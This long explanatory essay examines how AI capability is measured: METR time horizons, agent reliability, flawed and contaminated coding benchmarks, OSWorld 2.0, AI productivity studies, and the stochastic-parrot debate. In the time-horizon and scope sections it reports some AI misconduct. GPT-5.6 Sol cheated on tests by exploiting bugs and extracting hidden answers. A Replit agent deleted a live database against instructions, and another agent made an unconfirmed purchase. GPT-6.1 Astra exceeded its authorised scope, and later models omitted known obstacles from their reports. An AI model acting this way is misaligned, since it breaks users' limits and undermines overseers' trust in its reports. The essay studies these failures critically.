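| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min |
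| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon is twice that of GPT-5.4, but its 80 per cent horizon is only 16 minutes longer. A buyer who needs dependable work would greatly overestimate the difference between them by comparing only their 50 per cent horizons.

Even near its 50 per cent horizon, a model's chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours, always solved about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

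### What the curve can say about 99 per cent

Many jobs need a success rate above 80 per cent. The formula will give a 99 per cent horizon for any model, but the estimate is nearly worthless, because a small change in the slope of the curve makes a large difference that far from the middle. The two pairs of values for Opus 4.5 imply 99 per cent horizons of about 7 seconds and about 46 seconds. Between the two results, METR changed its tasks and the software that runs them, and corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve.

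METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, even a perfect model can't score above 99 per cent. METR does expect horizons at higher success rates to grow along a similar trend, since the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have done so. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but it doesn't tell us how long the 99 per cent horizon is now.

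Repeating each test more times would give a better estimate of a model's reliability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a perfect record doesn't prove a success rate of 100 per cent. If a model succeeds in six runs out of six, its true success rate could still be as low as 61 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At the same confidence level, it would take 299 successes in a row to show that a model succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time on one task.

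There are also doubts about the middle of the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are also hard to estimate precisely, because tasks of very different lengths in that range are about equally hard for a model.

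METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR said in January that it had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours and had estimated the times for the other 26. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" about the result for Opus 4.6, which had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

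Mistakes may also matter less in METR's tasks than in real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR itself acknowledges that very few of its tasks are "punishing". An agent that can make several false starts without failing will look more reliable than it would in a job where the first error is final.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

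- **11.3 hours** if cheating counts as failure (95 per cent interval 5 to 40 hours).
- **71 hours** if METR discards the runs with cheating (13 to 11,400 hours).
- **Over 270 hours** if cheating counts as success.

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for measuring reliability, because an employer who asks for a working program doesn't get one if the agent copies the expected output. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low as a measure of ability.

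Few time horizons are available for newer models. As of early October, METR's data file had none for any model released after Mythos Preview. METR's September check of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50 per cent horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes on tasks done without written reasoning, so the figure isn't comparable with METR's.

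Time horizons look much shorter in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task tests only one kind of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader account from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

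| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost on every run | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Coping with faults, changed data formats and rewording | Injected errors, altered tools, five paraphrases of each instruction |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches actual success | Asking the agent afterwards how confident it was |
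| Safety | Few breaches of the rules, and mild ones | A language model judging the records |

One measure of consistency gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At 80 per cent success, the score is only 0.36. The design keeps consistency separate from accuracy, so an agent that fails every run still gets a perfect score.

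Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

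This only seems to contradict METR's view that greater reliability drives progress on long tasks, because the two papers use "reliability" differently. METR uses it to mean that agents make fewer mistakes and recover from the ones they make, which raises the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability separately from the success rate, such as whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time.

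They acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, that each ran in a single harness, and that the safety judge was a model. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came before Opus 5 and Astra. Both later models did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at succeeding 20 times in a row on the business tasks, so the plateau in consistency may already be ending, at least for some kinds of work.

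### Confidence and invented facts

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if its confidence indicates which answers are likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude models.

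A perfectly calibrated model can still give its user no clue about which answers to check. This happens, for example, if it is right 80 per cent of the time and gives 80 per cent confidence for every answer. To be a useful guide, its confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but showed no clear improvement on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that always gives 80 per cent scores 0.16. A perfect score is 0, which requires full confidence in every right answer and zero confidence in every wrong one.

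Hallucination, in which a model produces a false statement as if it were fact, is partly a failure of this kind. A model whose training data did not include a minor poet's date of birth can still produce a plausible one, because a date is the likely continuation of the sentence. Scoring rules can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores more on average than admitting ignorance. A developer who trains or selects models by such a test will end up with models that guess. If the test also took off three points for each wrong answer, guessing would be worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence.

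### Staying within scope

An agent can also finish a job but do something along the way that nobody allowed. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent.

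In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. An agent with this fault could still have a high pass^k, since it may well complete the task every time while exceeding its permissions in the same way.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's report to decide what to check. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz gives his impression that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the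 user wanted and tends to expand the task. This is one commentator's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is negative.

### Whether people's mistakes excuse a model's

Chen and colleagues point out that people make mistakes too, which is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection from a model. METR also assumes that people will sometimes fail, since it averages only the times of those who succeeded. But two systems can fail equally often for very different reasons.

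An accountant who adds up a column wrongly once a month still knows how to add. Psychologists and linguists would call her mistake a failure of performance rather than competence. But if she got sums right when asked to "add" the figures and wrong when asked to "total" them, people would start to wonder whether she understood addition. Failures that depend on irrelevant wording are stronger evidence against general intelligence than random slips at the same rate. The evidence on rewording therefore counts against models, but less than it might seem to, because people are sensitive to wording too, and Rabanser and colleagues didn't test their paraphrases on people.

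An occasional success can also show competence, depending on the task. Nobody writes a correct 20-page proof by luck, so one correct proof in 20 attempts is good evidence that a model can find such proofs. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 99.7 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, so a high pass@20 (the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts) is not evidence of competence.

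Different people also make different mistakes, so a colleague often catches what an accountant missed. If a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake. A model with an accountant's error rate could therefore do much more damage than an accountant, although we can infer little from this about whether the model is intelligent.

The pattern of a model's errors, then, matters more than their rate in judging whether it is intelligent. The rate also matters in judging whether it can do a job, especially if no one is checking its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Unreliability is therefore a more direct objection to calling a model AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires a high degree of autonomy, than to calling it intelligent.

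Failures are easier to manage when they are predictable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A team that knows this can give the agents most of the monitoring and keep a programmer working on the code.

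## Why benchmark scores and everyday work diverge

OpenAI's agents succeed 25 per cent of the time on infrastructure code, while the best models score about 80 per cent on well-known coding benchmarks. OpenAI's jobs may be harder, which would explain part of the gap. Another part arises because the benchmarks measure something slightly different from everyday programming.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. A spelling test that a teacher reads aloud partly measures hearing, so a child with poor hearing can lose marks despite spelling well. A theory exam for learner drivers doesn't test how well they drive. Repeating a test doesn't fix either problem, because a model that passes twenty times in a row has only shown that it can reliably do what the test requires.

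### Leaked answers and faulty marking

Each task in the benchmark SWE-bench comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change. The change is accepted if it passes hidden tests taken from the human programmer's repair. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

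OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on that benchmark. At least six engineers had re-examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so working solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. For example, one task described only one of three faults that a programmer had repaired together, but its tests covered all three.

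The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to those 138 difficult tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500. If those were the only faulty tasks and nobody could pass them honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so much of the gap between that score and 100 may have been due to faulty tests rather than the models.

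Faulty tests of this kind lower a model's score, while contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, raises it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning named the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some tasks or repairs word for word, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

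OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of that benchmark. A filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

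Even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, fewer than 73 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are sound. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed broken tasks worth nearly 8 points. Some tests accepted incomplete work, but these made up only 4.1 per cent of the benchmark in the agents' count. The model must therefore also have met some requirements that were missing from the task or contradicted it, either by guessing correctly from the surrounding code or by remembering the answer. The engineers' higher counts lead to the same conclusion.

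### What a program can mark

These benchmarks rely on automated tests that programmers had already written. Marking takes little effort as a result, but the tests miss much of what a colleague would care about. A change can pass every test and still be hard to read, or repeat code that exists elsewhere in the project.

The tasks also lose their context. OpenAI points out that the original reports and repairs often came out of long exchanges between the people involved, and nobody wrote them as self-contained exam questions. A programmer who didn't understand a report could ask its author, but a model taking the benchmark has to guess, and the score doesn't measure whether it would have asked.

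*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes 108 computer jobs that restore some of this context. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts in an email account to bank records, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent must ask the user, played by another model, about one inconsistency. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the benchmark's first version.

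Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on a checked set of the older, short tasks. It completed 20.6 per cent of the new tasks, the best result of June 2026, at about $72 a task. The agents lost track of constraints, overlooked messages that arrived midway, and guessed when they should have asked. They seldom had trouble with clicking or coding. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort repairing their own mistakes. No model in the comparison finished a job that takes people more than 163 minutes.

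The tasks' realism is limited because a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90 per cent of them after learning the trades involved from tutorials and manuals. Even so, the drop from 83.5 to 20.6 per cent is good evidence that success at short computer tasks is a poor predictor of success at longer ones.

### Credit for unfinished work

*OSWorld 2.0* awards marks at an average of 27 checkpoints per task and reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines them in this way:

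partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Here N is the number of tasks, and sᵢ is the share of the marks that the agent earned on task i, from 0 to 1. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96 and a full score of zero.

The table gives the June results for the three models that could send several actions at once.

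| Model | Full score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 when partial work earns marks, but it finishes far fewer jobs. Which score matters depends on how easily someone can complete the work. If a report lacks one chart, someone can usually add it without redoing the rest. But an expense claim with the wrong account code comes back to the person who filed it, who may have to trace every receipt again to find the mistake.

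### When a score is too low

A poor set-up can also hide what a model can do. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9 per cent of the jobs when it could take one action per step and 18.2 per cent when it could take several. Most of the benchmark's official results come from agents that use only the mouse and keyboard, but *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets its agent send commands to the operating system. Changing the harness affected scores on ARC-AGI-3 much more.

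Until testers have tried a reasonable range of set-ups, a low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. The score can still be accurate for a particular buyer. For example, a company whose software allows only one action at a time will get the 13.9 per cent.

### Uneven ability

A bar exam covers a small part of the law, and examiners assume that a candidate who does well on it can handle the rest. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell argues that this assumption fails for LLMs, which can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks much the same to a person. She adds that examiners assume the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet.

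Some of her examples are now out of date. In 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. GPT-4, from 2023, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. Neither result is evidence about the models of late 2026. Even a correct answer to the kiwi problem would now prove little, because the problem has appeared in many articles and a model could have learned the answer from one of them.

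The general pattern persists even though the examples are out of date. In tests that included models from mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still did worse when requests were reworded. *OSWorld 2.0* shows that agents often still struggle with jobs people find easy. GPT-6 Astra mostly failed the same business tasks each time, which fits Mitchell's account, though those tasks might be hard for anyone.

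Mitchell also warns that a system can give right answers for the wrong reasons. In 2018 researchers described a network that identified cancerous skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of cancerous lesions more often included a ruler. Psychologists who study infants and animals design control conditions to catch such shortcuts, and Mitchell thinks AI researchers have been slow to adopt them.

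She concludes that any models of the world LLMs contain are unlike ours. That is plausible, but how uneven a mind's abilities look depends on who designs the test. People would look just as uneven on a test designed around a computer's strengths, since nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head.

### Agreement with human judgement

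In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how models differ from people. They converted 258 published experiments on common-sense reasoning into a standard form and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The tasks include judging how much blame someone deserves, what a speaker meant, and where a moving object will end up.

The measure is R², the squared correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer across the items of an experiment. It is 1 when the two sets of averages, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. For comparison, Wu and colleagues split the human participants into random halves and measured how well the halves agreed.

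| Experiments | Best model against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The human figures come from the 179 experiments with enough individual data, and they compare people from the same original sample. For a harder comparison, Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new participants for 15 of the experiments. Their answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is still clear, but smaller than the main figures suggest. The same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, sometimes within a single paper.

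Over those two years, agreement with people rose much more slowly than scores in science, mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that training favours subjects with answers a program can verify, which is reasonable but untested. A gain in R² also isn't equivalent to a gain in accuracy, and the mathematics and coding tests are public, so contamination may have exaggerated the gains there.

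A model can differ from people without being wrong. Suppose two careless drivers cause an accident together, and most participants blame the faster one while a model blames the one who was texting. There is no answer key for this question, so we can't mark the model's answer as a mistake. Even where an answer key exists, a model that avoids a common human error will agree with people less often because it is right.

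Wu and colleagues checked whether this could explain their results. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people were right 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model also tended to agree with people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Superior reasoning therefore doesn't seem to explain the low agreement, although these were only 11 of the 258 experiments. The disagreement matters most in jobs that involve anticipating how people will react. For example, an assistant that drafts replies to complaints has to know what an angry customer will find insulting.

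### More code, few more releases

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, and chose to measure output by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

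Some of that rise also occurred among employees who didn't use AI. After accounting for this, He and colleagues estimate that AI use was associated with a 46 per cent increase. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

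The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Programs did more of the reviewing. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which counts against a sudden fall in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't capture many defects, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Construct validity is a problem here too, because counting pull requests measures only activity, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

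Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of software development. They compared AI users among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level before AI |
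|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the commits include those made by agents that work alone, which can't publish releases themselves. Excluding those agents' commits, the increase was still about 140 per cent.

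Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. At each stage, the product needs both code and human effort, and extra code is a poor substitute for missing effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In the standard formula, giving both inputs equal weight for the sake of illustration, this means

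output = [½ × (code)⁻³ + ½ × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If human effort stays at 1 and code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, output would reach only 1.26, so further improvement in the code-writing model would add almost nothing unless the human stages also became faster.

More new applications appeared in three of four online marketplaces, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which.

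Neither study assigned AI tools at random, so some of the gains may have arisen because eager or busy developers were more likely to use them. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 4,867 developers at three companies and found that developers given AI tools completed 26 per cent more tasks. The trials used early autocomplete tools and the estimate had a wide margin of error, so they are better evidence that AI tools raise output than of how much they raise it today.

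### Failures of the model and delays around it

A shortage of releases can have causes unrelated to the model's ability. The model is at fault when an agent misreads a request and writes the wrong code, but not when correct code waits a week for the company to review it. An application may also work well and have no users because nobody needed it.

Code review is harder to classify. People check a model's code partly because the model makes mistakes that it doesn't detect, so a more reliable model would need less checking. But companies also review code from trusted employees, to spread knowledge of the code and to decide whether they want a change at all.

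A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to merge after their first human review than other requests of similar size by the same developer. They went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests the delay came more from waiting than from bad code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' requests merged faster than people's on average, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. He and colleagues compared requests of similar size, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

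In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that a person intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60 per cent of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30 per cent alone. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones.

Some of those interventions probably corrected mistakes, while others may have supplied a preference the researcher had forgotten to mention, as also happens with new colleagues. The figure includes both kinds. But the need for steering counts against a claim of AGI under OpenAI's charter, while a delay caused by a slow reviewer does not.

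### Reading one score

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which could be a full score or a partial one. If it is a full score, Astra finished nearly three-quarters of the jobs, while the best model in June finished a fifth. A partial score seems more likely. In June, GPT-5.5 had a full score of 13.0 and a partial score of 49.5, and OpenAI gives 65.7 for the next model after it, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rise to 65.7 is much easier to believe from 49.5 than from 13.0.

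If the score is partial, a reader can estimate how many jobs Astra finished:

partial score = F + (100 − F) × u

Here F is the percentage of jobs finished and u is the average share of the marks earned on unfinished jobs. For Opus 4.8 in June, u works out at 0.43. If u were the same for Astra, it would have finished about 52 per cent of the jobs. But a stronger model probably gets further before it fails, and if u were 0.6, Astra would have finished only about 32 per cent.

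The scores of 72.6 and June's 54.8 are also comparable only if they come from the same tasks and tools. The benchmark's designers issued a new release in August, and *RSIAgent* uses only the 82 tasks that run offline. It counts one of them as zero because the set-up failed, which can lower the score by up to 1.2 points. The score also doesn't show whether Astra performs better or worse than people. Two annotators completed each task while checking the benchmark, which shows that a careful person can do it but not how often an ordinary office worker would succeed.

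The score also leaves out some kinds of damage. In one run, an agent uploaded a project as instructed but also exposed a secret access key, a fault that the benchmark's designers record separately. Astra took about 40 minutes a task, less than half the time a person needs, but checking its work uses up part of the time saved. If the estimates above are roughly right, an office that gave Astra 100 such tasks would get between 30 and 50 back finished, and someone would have to check all 100 to find out which.

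## Parrots: repetition, recombination and what a real parrot learned

People who call language models parrots often mean that a model can score well on a benchmark by repeating answers it saw during training. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which made the comparison famous, uses it in a broader sense. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities ("stochastic" means involving chance) and "without any reference to meaning".

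Most of the paper concerns the harm that very large models might do. Bender and colleagues feared that people would assume fluent text came from someone who meant it and could be held accountable for it. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software mistranslated his Facebook greeting, "good morning", as "attack them".

People often run three claims together when they use the phrase, and different evidence would count against each.

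| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Repetition:** models reproduce their training text | Correct output that nobody had written before |
| **Recombination:** models join words by how they tend to occur together, and represent nothing of what the words describe | Something inside a network that tracks the situation described, and that the network uses to choose its words |
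| **No access to meaning:** a model's words mean nothing to it | An agreed account of meaning, and evidence that a model satisfies it |

Bender and colleagues claim that language models recombine text, not that they only repeat it. They discuss memorised text mainly as a privacy risk. Every LLM picks its tokens by probability, so no experiment could count against that part of their claim. But they also say that a model's text doesn't rest on "any model of the world", which researchers can test by looking for one. Their claim about meaning depends on what meaning is and whether text alone can supply it, which such experiments can't settle.

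### Word for word

Language models do repeat text from their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the openings of passages it had been trained on. They counted a passage as memorised if the model continued it exactly for 50 tokens, and estimated that it had memorised at least 1 per cent of the data. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to memorise passages that appeared many times in the data.

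A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found a more striking case in 2025, when they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. For about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, the model had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token excerpt exactly. An even chance requires an average probability of about 98.6 per cent for each correct token, since 0.986 to the 50th power is roughly one half, and no one guesses a novelist's wording that accurately. The same model had memorised only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

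The model can't only be repeating text, however, because it has too few weights to store most of its training text word for word. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 for each of its 70 billion weights. A weight is normally 16 bits, about enough to identify one token. Most of the training text therefore survives only in some condensed form, and the recombination claim is about what that form is.

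### A board inside the network

In 2021 there was good evidence that language models relied on superficial patterns. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had examined a test in which the model BERT chose the assumption that made an argument work. BERT scored 77 per cent, only slightly below untrained people. But words such as "not" were more common in the correct answers, and when Niven and Kao balanced the test so that these words were equally common in correct and incorrect answers, BERT's score fell to about 53 per cent, close to chance. Bender and colleagues cited results of this kind.

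A year later, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked inside a network instead. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a small language model to predict the next move in the board game Othello, where two players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no rules or description of the board.

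Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. On games that did begin that way, its top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time, so it wasn't replaying stored games.

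They then tested whether the network kept track of the board:

1. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, at many points in many games.
2. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from those numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. On a network with random weights, it was wrong about 26 per cent.
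3. They chose a position and one of its discs, and adjusted the activations until the probe read that disc as the opposite colour. The list of moves stayed the same.
4. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The last two steps matter most because a probe can find information that a network never uses. If the network hadn't used this board, changing it would have made no difference. Instead, its predictions mostly fit the altered position, averaging 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when Li and colleagues left the activations alone. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach.

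"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model can't have a model of the reader's mind or of the world, because its training data never included such things. A network trained to predict moves in Othello is a counterexample to that kind of argument. Its training data included no boards, yet it developed an internal representation of the board, because keeping track of the discs helps to predict moves.

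Othello is a simple game with exact rules, and a network may represent a messier world badly. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan, and it gave almost perfect directions. But the street map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist, and when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its success rate dropped to 67 per cent. A network can therefore do well in familiar conditions without having learned enough structure to cope with a detour.

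In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made similar interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated internal features that represented Texas and answered "Austin". The researchers replaced these features with those for California, and the answer became "Sacramento". A model that had only learned to put "Austin" after "Dallas" and "capital" wouldn't have changed its answer. The researchers also found a direct association between Dallas and Austin, so the model was using both this shortcut and the intermediate step of identifying the state.

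Another result from the same research supports the critics. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the one, the standard method in school textbooks. So the model apparently parroted its explanation, even though it had computed the sum. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so much of what happens inside these models is still unknown.

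### Proofs that nobody had written

A proof of an open problem is good evidence that a model isn't just repeating what others have written, as long as the problem really was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about. It had done a useful literature search but hadn't solved the problems itself.

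The results of 2026 are harder to explain in this way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the first LLM solution of a fairly famous problem to May, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. TNW counted 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI counted 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gave a count of 377 results. Many came with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The total is a poor measure of what the model achieved until mathematicians have checked more of the results.

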